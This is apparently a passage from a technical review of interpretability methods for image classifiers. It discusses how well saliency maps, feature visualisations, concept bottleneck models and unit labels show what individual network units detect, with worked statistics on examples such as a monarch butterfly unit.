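The blurred references also didn't quite match the participants' task. The sharp patch was the one that best activated the unit on its own, while participants had to find the patch whose loss would lower the activation most. These can be different patches. For the earlier unit that takes the larger of two strengths, the stronger patch alone gives the full activation, but covering it changes the activation little.

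Participants also never saw a map of the image they were judging. The result shows that people who have seen the important patch in nine images often cannot find it in a tenth, which is a problem for anyone who uses a few heatmaps to decide what a unit detects. It does not show that maps mark the wrong regions of the images they come from. A discrepancy map made with the same square would have given participants the right answer every time, because the researchers used those same measurements to define the right answer.

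Part of the difficulty came from the trials, because the difference in activation between the two versions varied widely and people did better when it was large. If a channel responds to a texture that fills the picture, for example, its average activation will fall by a similar amount wherever the square goes. Accuracy also varied by unit. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to something yellow and black but scored below chance on another. Choosing units at random makes the result more representative of the network, but it also includes units that may have no simple description, and reference images couldn't help people with those.

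An easier task gave a very different result. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people chose which of two different photographs activated a unit more. Crowd workers were right 84 per cent of the time with natural references and 65 per cent with feature visualisations. The scores from the two tasks are not directly comparable, because this experiment covered only nine of the units and two different photographs are easier to tell apart than two copies of one. Still, recognising the kind of photograph that activates a unit seems much easier than knowing which part of it matters.

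### MACO and the effect of a mask

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a similar task to evaluate MACO, a method for making feature visualisations. MACO keeps the balance of coarse and fine detail in the artificial image at the average for natural photographs, and adjusts only how the detail is arranged. It can also mask the image by averaging the gradients at each pixel during the optimisation and fading out the areas where they were small, which leaves the parts that affected the unit most.

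The analysis covered 174 participants, who saw masked MACO images, unmasked MACO images, images from an older method, or no references. Compared with no references, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with masked MACO images and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. The difference between these two was not statistically significant, so the study provides no evidence that the mask helped.

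This is a weak test of location cues for hidden units, because all the units were class outputs of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, for classes such as peacock and broccoli. Someone who recognises a peacock in the artificial image can look for one in the photograph with little need for a mask.

Accuracy in the study also depended on where the squares were placed. In a pilot, the researchers placed them as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and participants without references were right 83 per cent of the time. The less harmful square often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious, so for the main study the researchers moved it onto another object or another part of the same object. With hidden units, participants without references had been right only 60 per cent of the time under the original placement, perhaps because a hidden unit depends less reliably on the main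 object than a class output does. Accuracy on this task therefore means little without the score of people who saw no references.

### Units trained to represent a concept

A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit is trained to predict one named concept, and the model classifies the image from those predictions. Since we know what each unit is meant to represent, we can compare its map with the place where the concept appears. Most studies use CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species in which annotators marked the positions of 15 body parts. The usual version has 112 concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape.

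Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made saliency maps for units of known meaning. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three methods they tried. The evidence was a set of example pictures, and the researchers acknowledged that existing saliency methods might be unsuitable for these models.

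Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the distance from a map's highest-scoring pixel to the marked part. This distance averaged about 100 pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, in images 299 pixels wide, and was about a third larger for most parts with integrated gradients. Always guessing the centre would be off by 114 pixels on average if parts were spread evenly over the image. The model still predicted the concepts with 97 per cent accuracy.

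Later studies mostly count how often a map highlights the right part of the image. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a score for this, based on whether the region that a map assigns to a concept matches the annotated part. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), Yan, Feng and colleagues adapted the score to compare twelve existing models with their own, EA-CBM, which they trained to place its evidence inside annotated regions. They made a Grad-CAM map for each concept and counted a hit if a 90×90-pixel window around the map's brightest point touched the concept's annotated region.

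| Dataset | Hit rate, twelve existing models | Hit rate, EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 22.4–56.2% | 98.4% |
| PACO-LVIS (object parts) | 30.3–56.0% | 83.2% |
| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 36.0–59.5% | 89.7% |
| MonuMAI (architecture) | 44.7–64.5% | 91.0% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 47.7–88.2% | 99.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 17.5–91.3% | 99.9% |

The window spans 40 per cent of the image's width, which inflates these rates. A brightest point placed at random would hit a region covering 1 per cent of the image about a quarter of the time, so the lowest rates on CUB are close to chance. A point on a bird's throat could also count as a hit for its bill.

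A network can predict concepts well without locating them well. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network on CUB without the location objectives, its hit rate was 17.8 per cent, but it predicted the concepts slightly better than it did with them. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) also found that supervising location helps: training on the marked positions of bird parts raised the share of attention maps that pointed to the right part from 8.0 to 70.4 per cent.

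### When a map misses the part

Suppose the map for a "tail colour" unit highlights the bird's head. The map may be wrong, or the unit's activation may really depend on the head, because birds with that kind of head usually have that kind of tail. The hit rate is the same in both cases. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, the Grad-CAM maps could well be wrong, because all the models used a vision transformer, in which a token's position need not match the part of the image its content came from.

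Editing one region at a time can distinguish between these explanations. A researcher covers only the tail, then only the head, and compares each response with the unit's response when a region of the same size is covered elsewhere.

| Fall when the tail is covered | Fall when the head is covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The unit uses the tail, and the map is wrong |
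| Small | Large | The unit uses the head, and the map is right |
| Large | Large | The unit needs both, and the map is incomplete |
| Small | Small | Either part is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

In the last case, covering both parts at once would show whether either one is enough.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out one bird part at a time. A standard model's concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.113 when they covered the part named in the concept and 0.107 when they covered an unrelated part. They conclude that the model infers a tail's colour from the body or head. The scores certainly do not depend specifically on the named part, so when saliency maps miss that part, the maps are probably not always wrong. But both changes are small, as in the last row of the table, so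 the tail may still be one of several sources of evidence that are each sufficient.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also deletes a concept's image region and then measures the concept's score. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of this kind in which the scores of models trained without human concept labels kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the deletion.

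### A network whose evidence can be traced exactly

Saralajew and colleagues removed the uncertainty about the map by using BagNet-33, a network in which each position in the final grid depends on a patch of only 33×33 pixels. A concept's score is its highest value over all positions, so they could trace it to a single patch without a saliency method. If that patch is on the wrong part of the bird, the unit is using the wrong evidence.

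A patch counted as a hit if its distance from the named part was within 15 per cent of the diagonal of the box around the bird. With the usual CUB labels, the hit rate was 80 per cent for concepts about the head but only 18 per cent for concepts about the body. Units for body, wing and tail concepts mostly responded to the head.

This happens because the usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if the tail is out of sight. A unit can therefore predict "brown tail" by recognising the species, often most easily from the head. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on labels made for each photograph, the hit rate for body concepts rose to 46 per cent and the rate for head concepts fell to 59 per cent. Better labels solved only part of the problem, since the tail and leg rates were still only 8 and 4 per cent.

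Blurring parts of the bird supported this explanation. In the model trained on the usual labels, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and by 0.135 for concepts about other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept with a vector as well as a score, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a random mask. The blur still changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, so the model was using information that its concept scores did not reflect.

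EA-CBM shows the opposite problem, where a map is in the right place but the unit depends only weakly on that region. Part of its training compares the effect of altering a named region with that of altering another region. Leaving this part out changed hit rates by about one point at most. But removing the named region then lowered concept scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations across the six datasets, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 with the full training. A high hit rate therefore does not show how much the unit depends on the highlighted pixels.

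### Planted features

Another way to know which region a map should highlight is to plant a feature by building images in which only one region provides evidence for the concept. A unit that predicts the concept accurately must use that region, so a map that misses it must be wrong.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with 10,000 artificial images, each containing three playing cards drawn at random from 52. Each concept was one card, such as the four of clubs. The model's concept accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for always answering "absent". The other two cards provide almost no information about whether the four of clubs is present, so the unit has to use the card itself.

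For most concepts, 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance fell on the right card. In a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30 to 40 per cent, about what an even split between three cards would give. Relevance propagation therefore found the main evidence but still assigned a fifth or more of the relevance to cards that were almost useless for the prediction.

In another version of the images, some cards always appeared together, such as the two and four of hearts. Concept accuracy was again almost perfect, but for most concepts little of the relevance fell on the right card. Nothing in the training data distinguished the two of hearts from the four, so a unit named "two of hearts" could respond to the four and still be right. The maps worked better for the four of clubs and the four of spades, which appeared in more than one combination.

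Real images gave less clear results. On chest X-rays, at most about 40 per cent of the positive relevance fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Furby and colleagues made these maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, a method that failed the randomisation tests. The model's concept accuracy was also only 75 per cent, so the low share could be due to either the maps or the units.

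Even when a feature is planted well in a unit, the unit may still respond to other things. Raman and colleagues made images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, chosen independently. In their standard model, covering the named shape changed its concept score by 0.500 on average, and covering another shape changed it by 0.052. If covering a shape removed all evidence of what it was, the model would give every covered shape the same score. Since half the shapes are triangles and half are squares, the average change would then be 0.5 whatever that score was.

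A CEM trained on these images also predicted every concept correctly, but its scores changed by 0.380 when the researchers covered the named shape and by 0.355 when they covered another one. Covering shapes did not reveal a similar weakness in the standard model, but when the researchers searched for the most damaging changes outside the named shape, they could move the model's score from one end of the scale to the other. High accuracy on planted features shows that a unit uses the right region, but researchers still need to change the rest of the image to find out what else affects the unit.

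## From a highlighted region to a claim about what the unit detects

Nobody assigns concepts to the hidden units of an ordinary image classifier, so a researcher who says that a channel detects lamps has inferred it from the channel's behaviour. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The map marks the part of each image that drives the unit.
2. Across the unit's top-activating images, the marked regions show the same kind of object.
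3. The top-activating images represent the unit's behaviour in general.
4. The unit responds to the object itself, and not to a texture, colour or setting that usually accompanies it.

If all four hold, the unit detects the object. The tests of occlusion, saliency, activation and class maps concern whether a map marks the right region, but even a perfect map doesn't establish the rest of the argument. A map could correctly mark a lamp in every top image even if the unit also fires, less strongly, on hats, or responds to any bright cone.

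### Object units in a network trained on scenes

The best-known evidence that hidden units act as object detectors comes from Places-CNN, an AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2014. For each unit, crowd workers saw the 60 top-activating images, cut down to the regions where the unit was active. They named the common theme, marked images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six categories, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores to each set, which workers had to reject before submitting.

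A unit's top-image precision is the share of its top images that fit the theme, so a unit with 51 fitting images out of 60 scores 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer scored above 75 per cent. Themes in early layers were mostly simple, while later layers had more objects and scenes. In the pool5 layer, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, each for a different type of lamp. They classed 115 of the layer's 256 units as not detecting objects. The training labels named only scenes, such as "bedroom", so the network had learned to pick out lamps without any label for them.

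Zhou and colleagues then tested the units on 8,220 photographs from the SUN database, in which people had outlined the objects. Many units located their objects well. This is stronger evidence than the top 60 images, because nobody had chosen these photographs for how strongly they activated the unit. The number of units for each type of object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped it recognise scenes.

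### Removing single units

A unit could match an object by coincidence, without the later layers using its output. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested this by setting one unit's weights and bias to zero and measuring the network's accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

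These results countered an objection from Ari Morcos and colleagues, who had found that units selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units, and warned that studying them might be misleading. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a unit's importance to a single class.

Some class will always lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed, even if the effect is random. Suppose removing a unit randomly turned 5 per cent of each class's answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit of 365 classes would lose about 7 percentage points. The losses for hostels, bedrooms and waterfalls are well beyond that, and they occur in classes that make sense. It is less striking that, for more than half of conv5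 units, removing the unit lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When they kept those 20 units and removed the layer's other 492, accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent.

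Ablation shows that later layers use a unit's output, but it does not test what makes the unit fire. A unit that responded to patterned bedspreads would help the network recognise bedrooms, as a bed detector would, and removing either would reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

### What sixty images can show

Top-image precision measures how well a label fits the images, and a vague enough label fits any set of images. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit every image that activates it, so both have perfect precision, though only "pet" is right. (They call this score "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, which swaps the two roles.)

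They turned this example into a test. They took a unit's best label, marked the concept as present in randomly chosen additional inputs until the number of marked inputs had doubled, and checked whether the label's score fell. Across units from several vision and language models, the score based on top activations did not fall for any unit, while IoU fell for 99.8 per cent of them.

In the crowd study, the same worker named the theme and judged which images fitted it, so a loose theme would have raised the unit's score. A unit can also pass the 75 per cent cut-off when 14 of its 60 images don't fit the theme. If those 14 have something in common, that shared feature may be a second trigger for the unit.

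The number of units that seem to have an object theme also depends on which images people see. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed volunteers 100 feature visualisations per unit and asked whether the images had a concrete object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of viewers said yes for only 4 per cent of the units in AlexNet's conv5 layer, compared with 59 per cent of the output units. Each output unit is trained to recognise a named class, so the generated images must partly explain why that second figure is not higher. The task also excluded colours and textures, which the earlier crowd study counted as valid themes.

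### A monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues' main challenge concerns the images below the top 60. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet, kept the 721,536 images it classified correctly, and used the class labels in place of workers' descriptions. One of the most selective units was number 1199 in fc6, the first fully connected layer. It is a single neuron with no grid of positions, and it takes input from the whole image. Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of its top 60 images, a precision of 0.98, so the unit counts as a monarch detector under the 75 per cent criterion.

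However, the image set contained 1,241 monarchs, and their activations covered the unit's whole range, from zero for 72 of them to a maximum of 95, with an average of 39. Since the set included only correctly classified images, the network recognised those 72 butterflies without any contribution from this unit.

Gale and colleagues also point out that only 59 of the 1,241 monarch images are above the threshold that admits the top 60 images, a hit rate of 5 per cent. We can learn little about the unit from this hit rate, because even a perfect monarch detector would have 60 monarchs at most above that threshold, which is also 5 per cent.

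A better measure is the percentage of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class does. The highest score for any hidden unit was 8 per cent, from an fc7 unit that responded to monarch butterflies. At least one image from another class therefore activated that unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch images did. A single mislabelled photograph could cause this, but the scores were also low when Gale and colleagues used a lower threshold that allowed 5 per cent of the images above it to come from other classes. This is good evidence that a unit's top images do not represent the rest of its activity.

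### How 99 per cent false alarms can go with good discrimination

The paper's most striking figure is that more than 99 per cent of the images that activate the butterfly unit above its best threshold do not show monarchs. Gale and colleagues chose that threshold to maximise informedness, which is

informedness = hit rate + specificity − 1 = hit rate − false-positive rate.

The hit rate is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other images above it. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Informedness is 0 for a unit that cannot distinguish monarchs from other images and 1 for a perfect detector. The butterfly unit scored 0.82.

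According to the paper's results section, the 99 per cent "false alarm rate" is the share of images above the threshold that are not monarchs. It cannot be the false-positive rate, which is how the methods section defines the term, because informedness could then not exceed 0.01. The share depends heavily on how rare monarchs are, which here is 1 image in 581.

The paper's figures imply that at most about 98.7 per cent of the images above the threshold are not monarchs, so "over 99 per cent" seems slightly too high. Since 72 of the 1,241 monarchs have zero activation, at most 1,169 can be above the threshold, which is a hit rate of 0.942. With an informedness of 0.82, that hit rate implies a false-positive rate of 0.122, or about 87,900 of the 720,295 other images. Those are 98.7 per cent of the roughly 89,000 images above the threshold. A lower hit rate would imply a lower share.

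The table keeps the unit's hit rate at 0.942 and its false-positive rate at 0.122, and changes only how common monarchs are.

| Monarchs in the image set | Images above the threshold that show no monarch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 93% |
| 1 in 581 | 98.7% |

The unit carries some information about monarchs, which are nearly eight times as common among images that activate it above the threshold as in the whole set. But inferring from such an activation that an ImageNet image shows a monarch would almost always be wrong.

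The same arithmetic applies to a unit that supporters of object detectors put forward. Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 of their scene network responded to aeroplanes, though the training labels included only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". On ImageNet, where two of the 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, the unit distinguished these from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of hit rate and specificity, so the unit's informedness is 0.71, lower than the butterfly unit's. If the hit rate and specificity were equal and 1 image in 500 showed an aeroplane, 98.8 per cent of the images above the threshold would show no aeroplane.

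The comparison is rough because the two groups used different networks and selections of images. It still suggests that they disagree more about what counts as detecting something than about how units behave.

### What "detects" should require

Gale and colleagues suggest that, as a minimum standard, an object detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. For monarchs, this means at least 621 hits, and at 621 hits the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.09 per cent. The standard would be far easier to meet in a set where half the images were monarchs, so meeting it means little unless the researcher also says which images were used.

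No single score is enough to show that a label fits a unit, because some scores can be high when the label is too broad and others when it is too narrow. Suppose that of 100,000 photographs, 5,000 show insects, 1,000 of those show butterflies, and 200 of those show monarchs. A unit fires on exactly the butterfly photographs, and equally strongly for every species. Here, IoU compares sets of images instead of sets of pixels.

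| Label | Top-image precision | Hit rate | Informedness | Firing images that don't fit the label | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch | 20% | 100% | 0.99 | 80% | 0.2 |
| Butterfly | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Insect | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.2 |

Top-image precision cannot rule out "insect". Informedness hardly penalises "monarch", because 800 wrong images are few compared with the 99,800 that are not monarchs. The hit rate and the share of misfits together identify the right label, and so does IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues found something similar when they compared 18 ways of scoring labels. Only five could detect both kinds of error: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others failed mostly on concepts that are rare in the data, as most objects are.

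A label that is too narrow could explain some of the butterfly unit's false alarms, but not most of them. ImageNet has several other classes of butterfly, yet all butterflies together make up less than 1 per cent of its images. If the hit rate is near its maximum, about 12 per cent of all other images are above the threshold. At moderate activations, the unit must therefore be responding to something much more general than butterflies.

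A low hit rate can also mean that the label is too broad. Each of the six lamp units in Places-CNN responds to one type of lamp, so it would miss most lamps. The six units together might still detect lamps well.

A separate requirement is that later layers use the unit, which only interventions such as ablation can test. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units harms the matching classes more than others, but deny that this makes the units object detectors. They are right that a useful unit need not be accurate. A network can combine hundreds of weak signals, so a unit that is usually wrong when it fires may still improve the final classification.

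### Lower activations and several triggers

A unit's top images represent all its activity only if the unit responds to the same thing at every level of activation. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and gave each range the label that best overlapped with its active regions. A label could combine up to three concepts, as in "sky OR building".

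In the last layer of a ResNet-18, labels tended to become more specific as activation rose. Unit 455 responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The lowest range often had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". The method produced the same kind of label for networks with random weights, so La Rosa and colleagues treat these labels as the default when activations have no particular meaning. These labels appeared in the lowest range of 93 per cent of units and the second-lowest range of 37 per cent, but hardly ever in higher ranges.

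Looking only at the highest activations, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had previously judged that 31 per cent of units respond to unrelated concepts. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five activation ranges, the share was about 85 per cent. They warn that this count is subjective. The standard is also demanding, because one unrelated label among the five is enough to count a unit as responding to unrelated concepts.

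The labels fit loosely. Even in the highest range, on average only 22 per cent of the active area lay in regions that matched the label, so some of the changes between ranges may come from the labelling rather than the unit.

The network's predictions depend on lower activations as well as the highest ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked activations in different ranges and found that masking the lower ranges changed the predictions about as much as masking the highest. The lower ranges probably cover many more positions, so each activation in them may matter less.

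A unit with several triggers can still have a simple description, such as "cat faces or car fronts". The top images for such a unit could all show cats if cats activate it slightly more than cars do. Looking at 60 images from further down the ranking would be an easy way to find the cars.

### The object or what comes with it

La Rosa and colleagues point out that if every aeroplane in a unit's top images is in the sky, we cannot tell from those images whether the unit responds to planes in general or only to planes in the sky. More photographs of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs images that show planes and sky separately, such as a plane in a hangar and an empty sky. The same approach works for textures and colours. To find out whether a unit responds to zebras or only to their stripes, one could test it with a striped sofa and a zebra without stripes.

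Testing on a different collection of images partly separates an object from its usual surroundings. The aeroplane unit learned from scenes such as runways and hangars, but it also succeeds on ImageNet's object photographs, so it is less likely to respond only to runways. It could still be responding to the sky, which is behind many aeroplanes in both collections.

A unit's response can also depend on something missing from its top images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. In a ResNet-50, image patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress one channel important for recognising Border collies. A map of a Border collie photograph cannot mark the missing Leonberger, and the top-activating images tend not to contain one.

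To measure how common this is, they took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the final layer before the classifier and pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the unit least.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
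| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19, the least-activating patches reduced the average activation by 68 per cent, while random patches reduced it by 10 per cent. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 83 and 11 per cent. Covering a corner of the image therefore explains little of the effect in these two networks. The difference between the two kinds of patch is much smaller in the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at a unit's least-activating images as well as its most-activating ones, and computing saliency maps on images that contain the suppressing concept. Those maps must keep their negative values to show the suppression.

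### Testing labels on new images

Several recent methods treat a label as a hypothesis and test it on images that were not used to choose it. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) retrieves images of the concept from the web. It confirms the label if at least 80 per cent of them activate the unit and a statistical test shows that the unit responds differently to images of other concepts.

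A high hit rate alone would be weak evidence that a unit detects a particular class. Gale and colleagues found that 99 per cent of bus images positively activated a VGG-16 unit that supposedly detects buses, but so did 64 per cent of other images. The statistical test helps rule out units that respond equally to everything. But with enough images, even a small difference in response becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters too.

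In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generate pictures from the label instead of searching the web for them. They then count how many activate the unit above the level that only 1 per cent of ordinary images reach. For one ResNet-18 unit, the labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" had both seemed to fit the images that activated it most. Of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat", 98 per cent passed the threshold, compared with 26 per cent for "small round beards".

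On a ResNet-50, the labels from six earlier methods produced images that passed this threshold 45 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Roughly half the images showing a unit's supposed concept therefore did not activate it strongly. The new method reached 86 per cent, partly because it discards labels with below-average scores and skips units without a clear preference. Without discarding labels, it scored 73 per cent.

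Generated images cannot reveal that a label is too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs but is labelled "poodle", every generated poodle will activate it and the label will pass the test. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of tests that use generated images, because the images show only what the label mentions. To find the other dogs, one has to look at ordinary images that activate the unit and check whether the label fits them.

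In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used people's judgments to estimate the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept over all images, instead of asking only whether the label fits the images that activate the unit most. Having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label. They reduced the total cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images, correcting the estimate for that choice, and combining people's answers in a way that allows for mistakes.

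Allowing for mistakes matters because the raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and such errors matter more when a concept is rare, as did the butterfly unit's false alarms. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

In the full comparison, a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, produced the best labels overall. It did better than methods that use large language models to write a description from a unit's top images.
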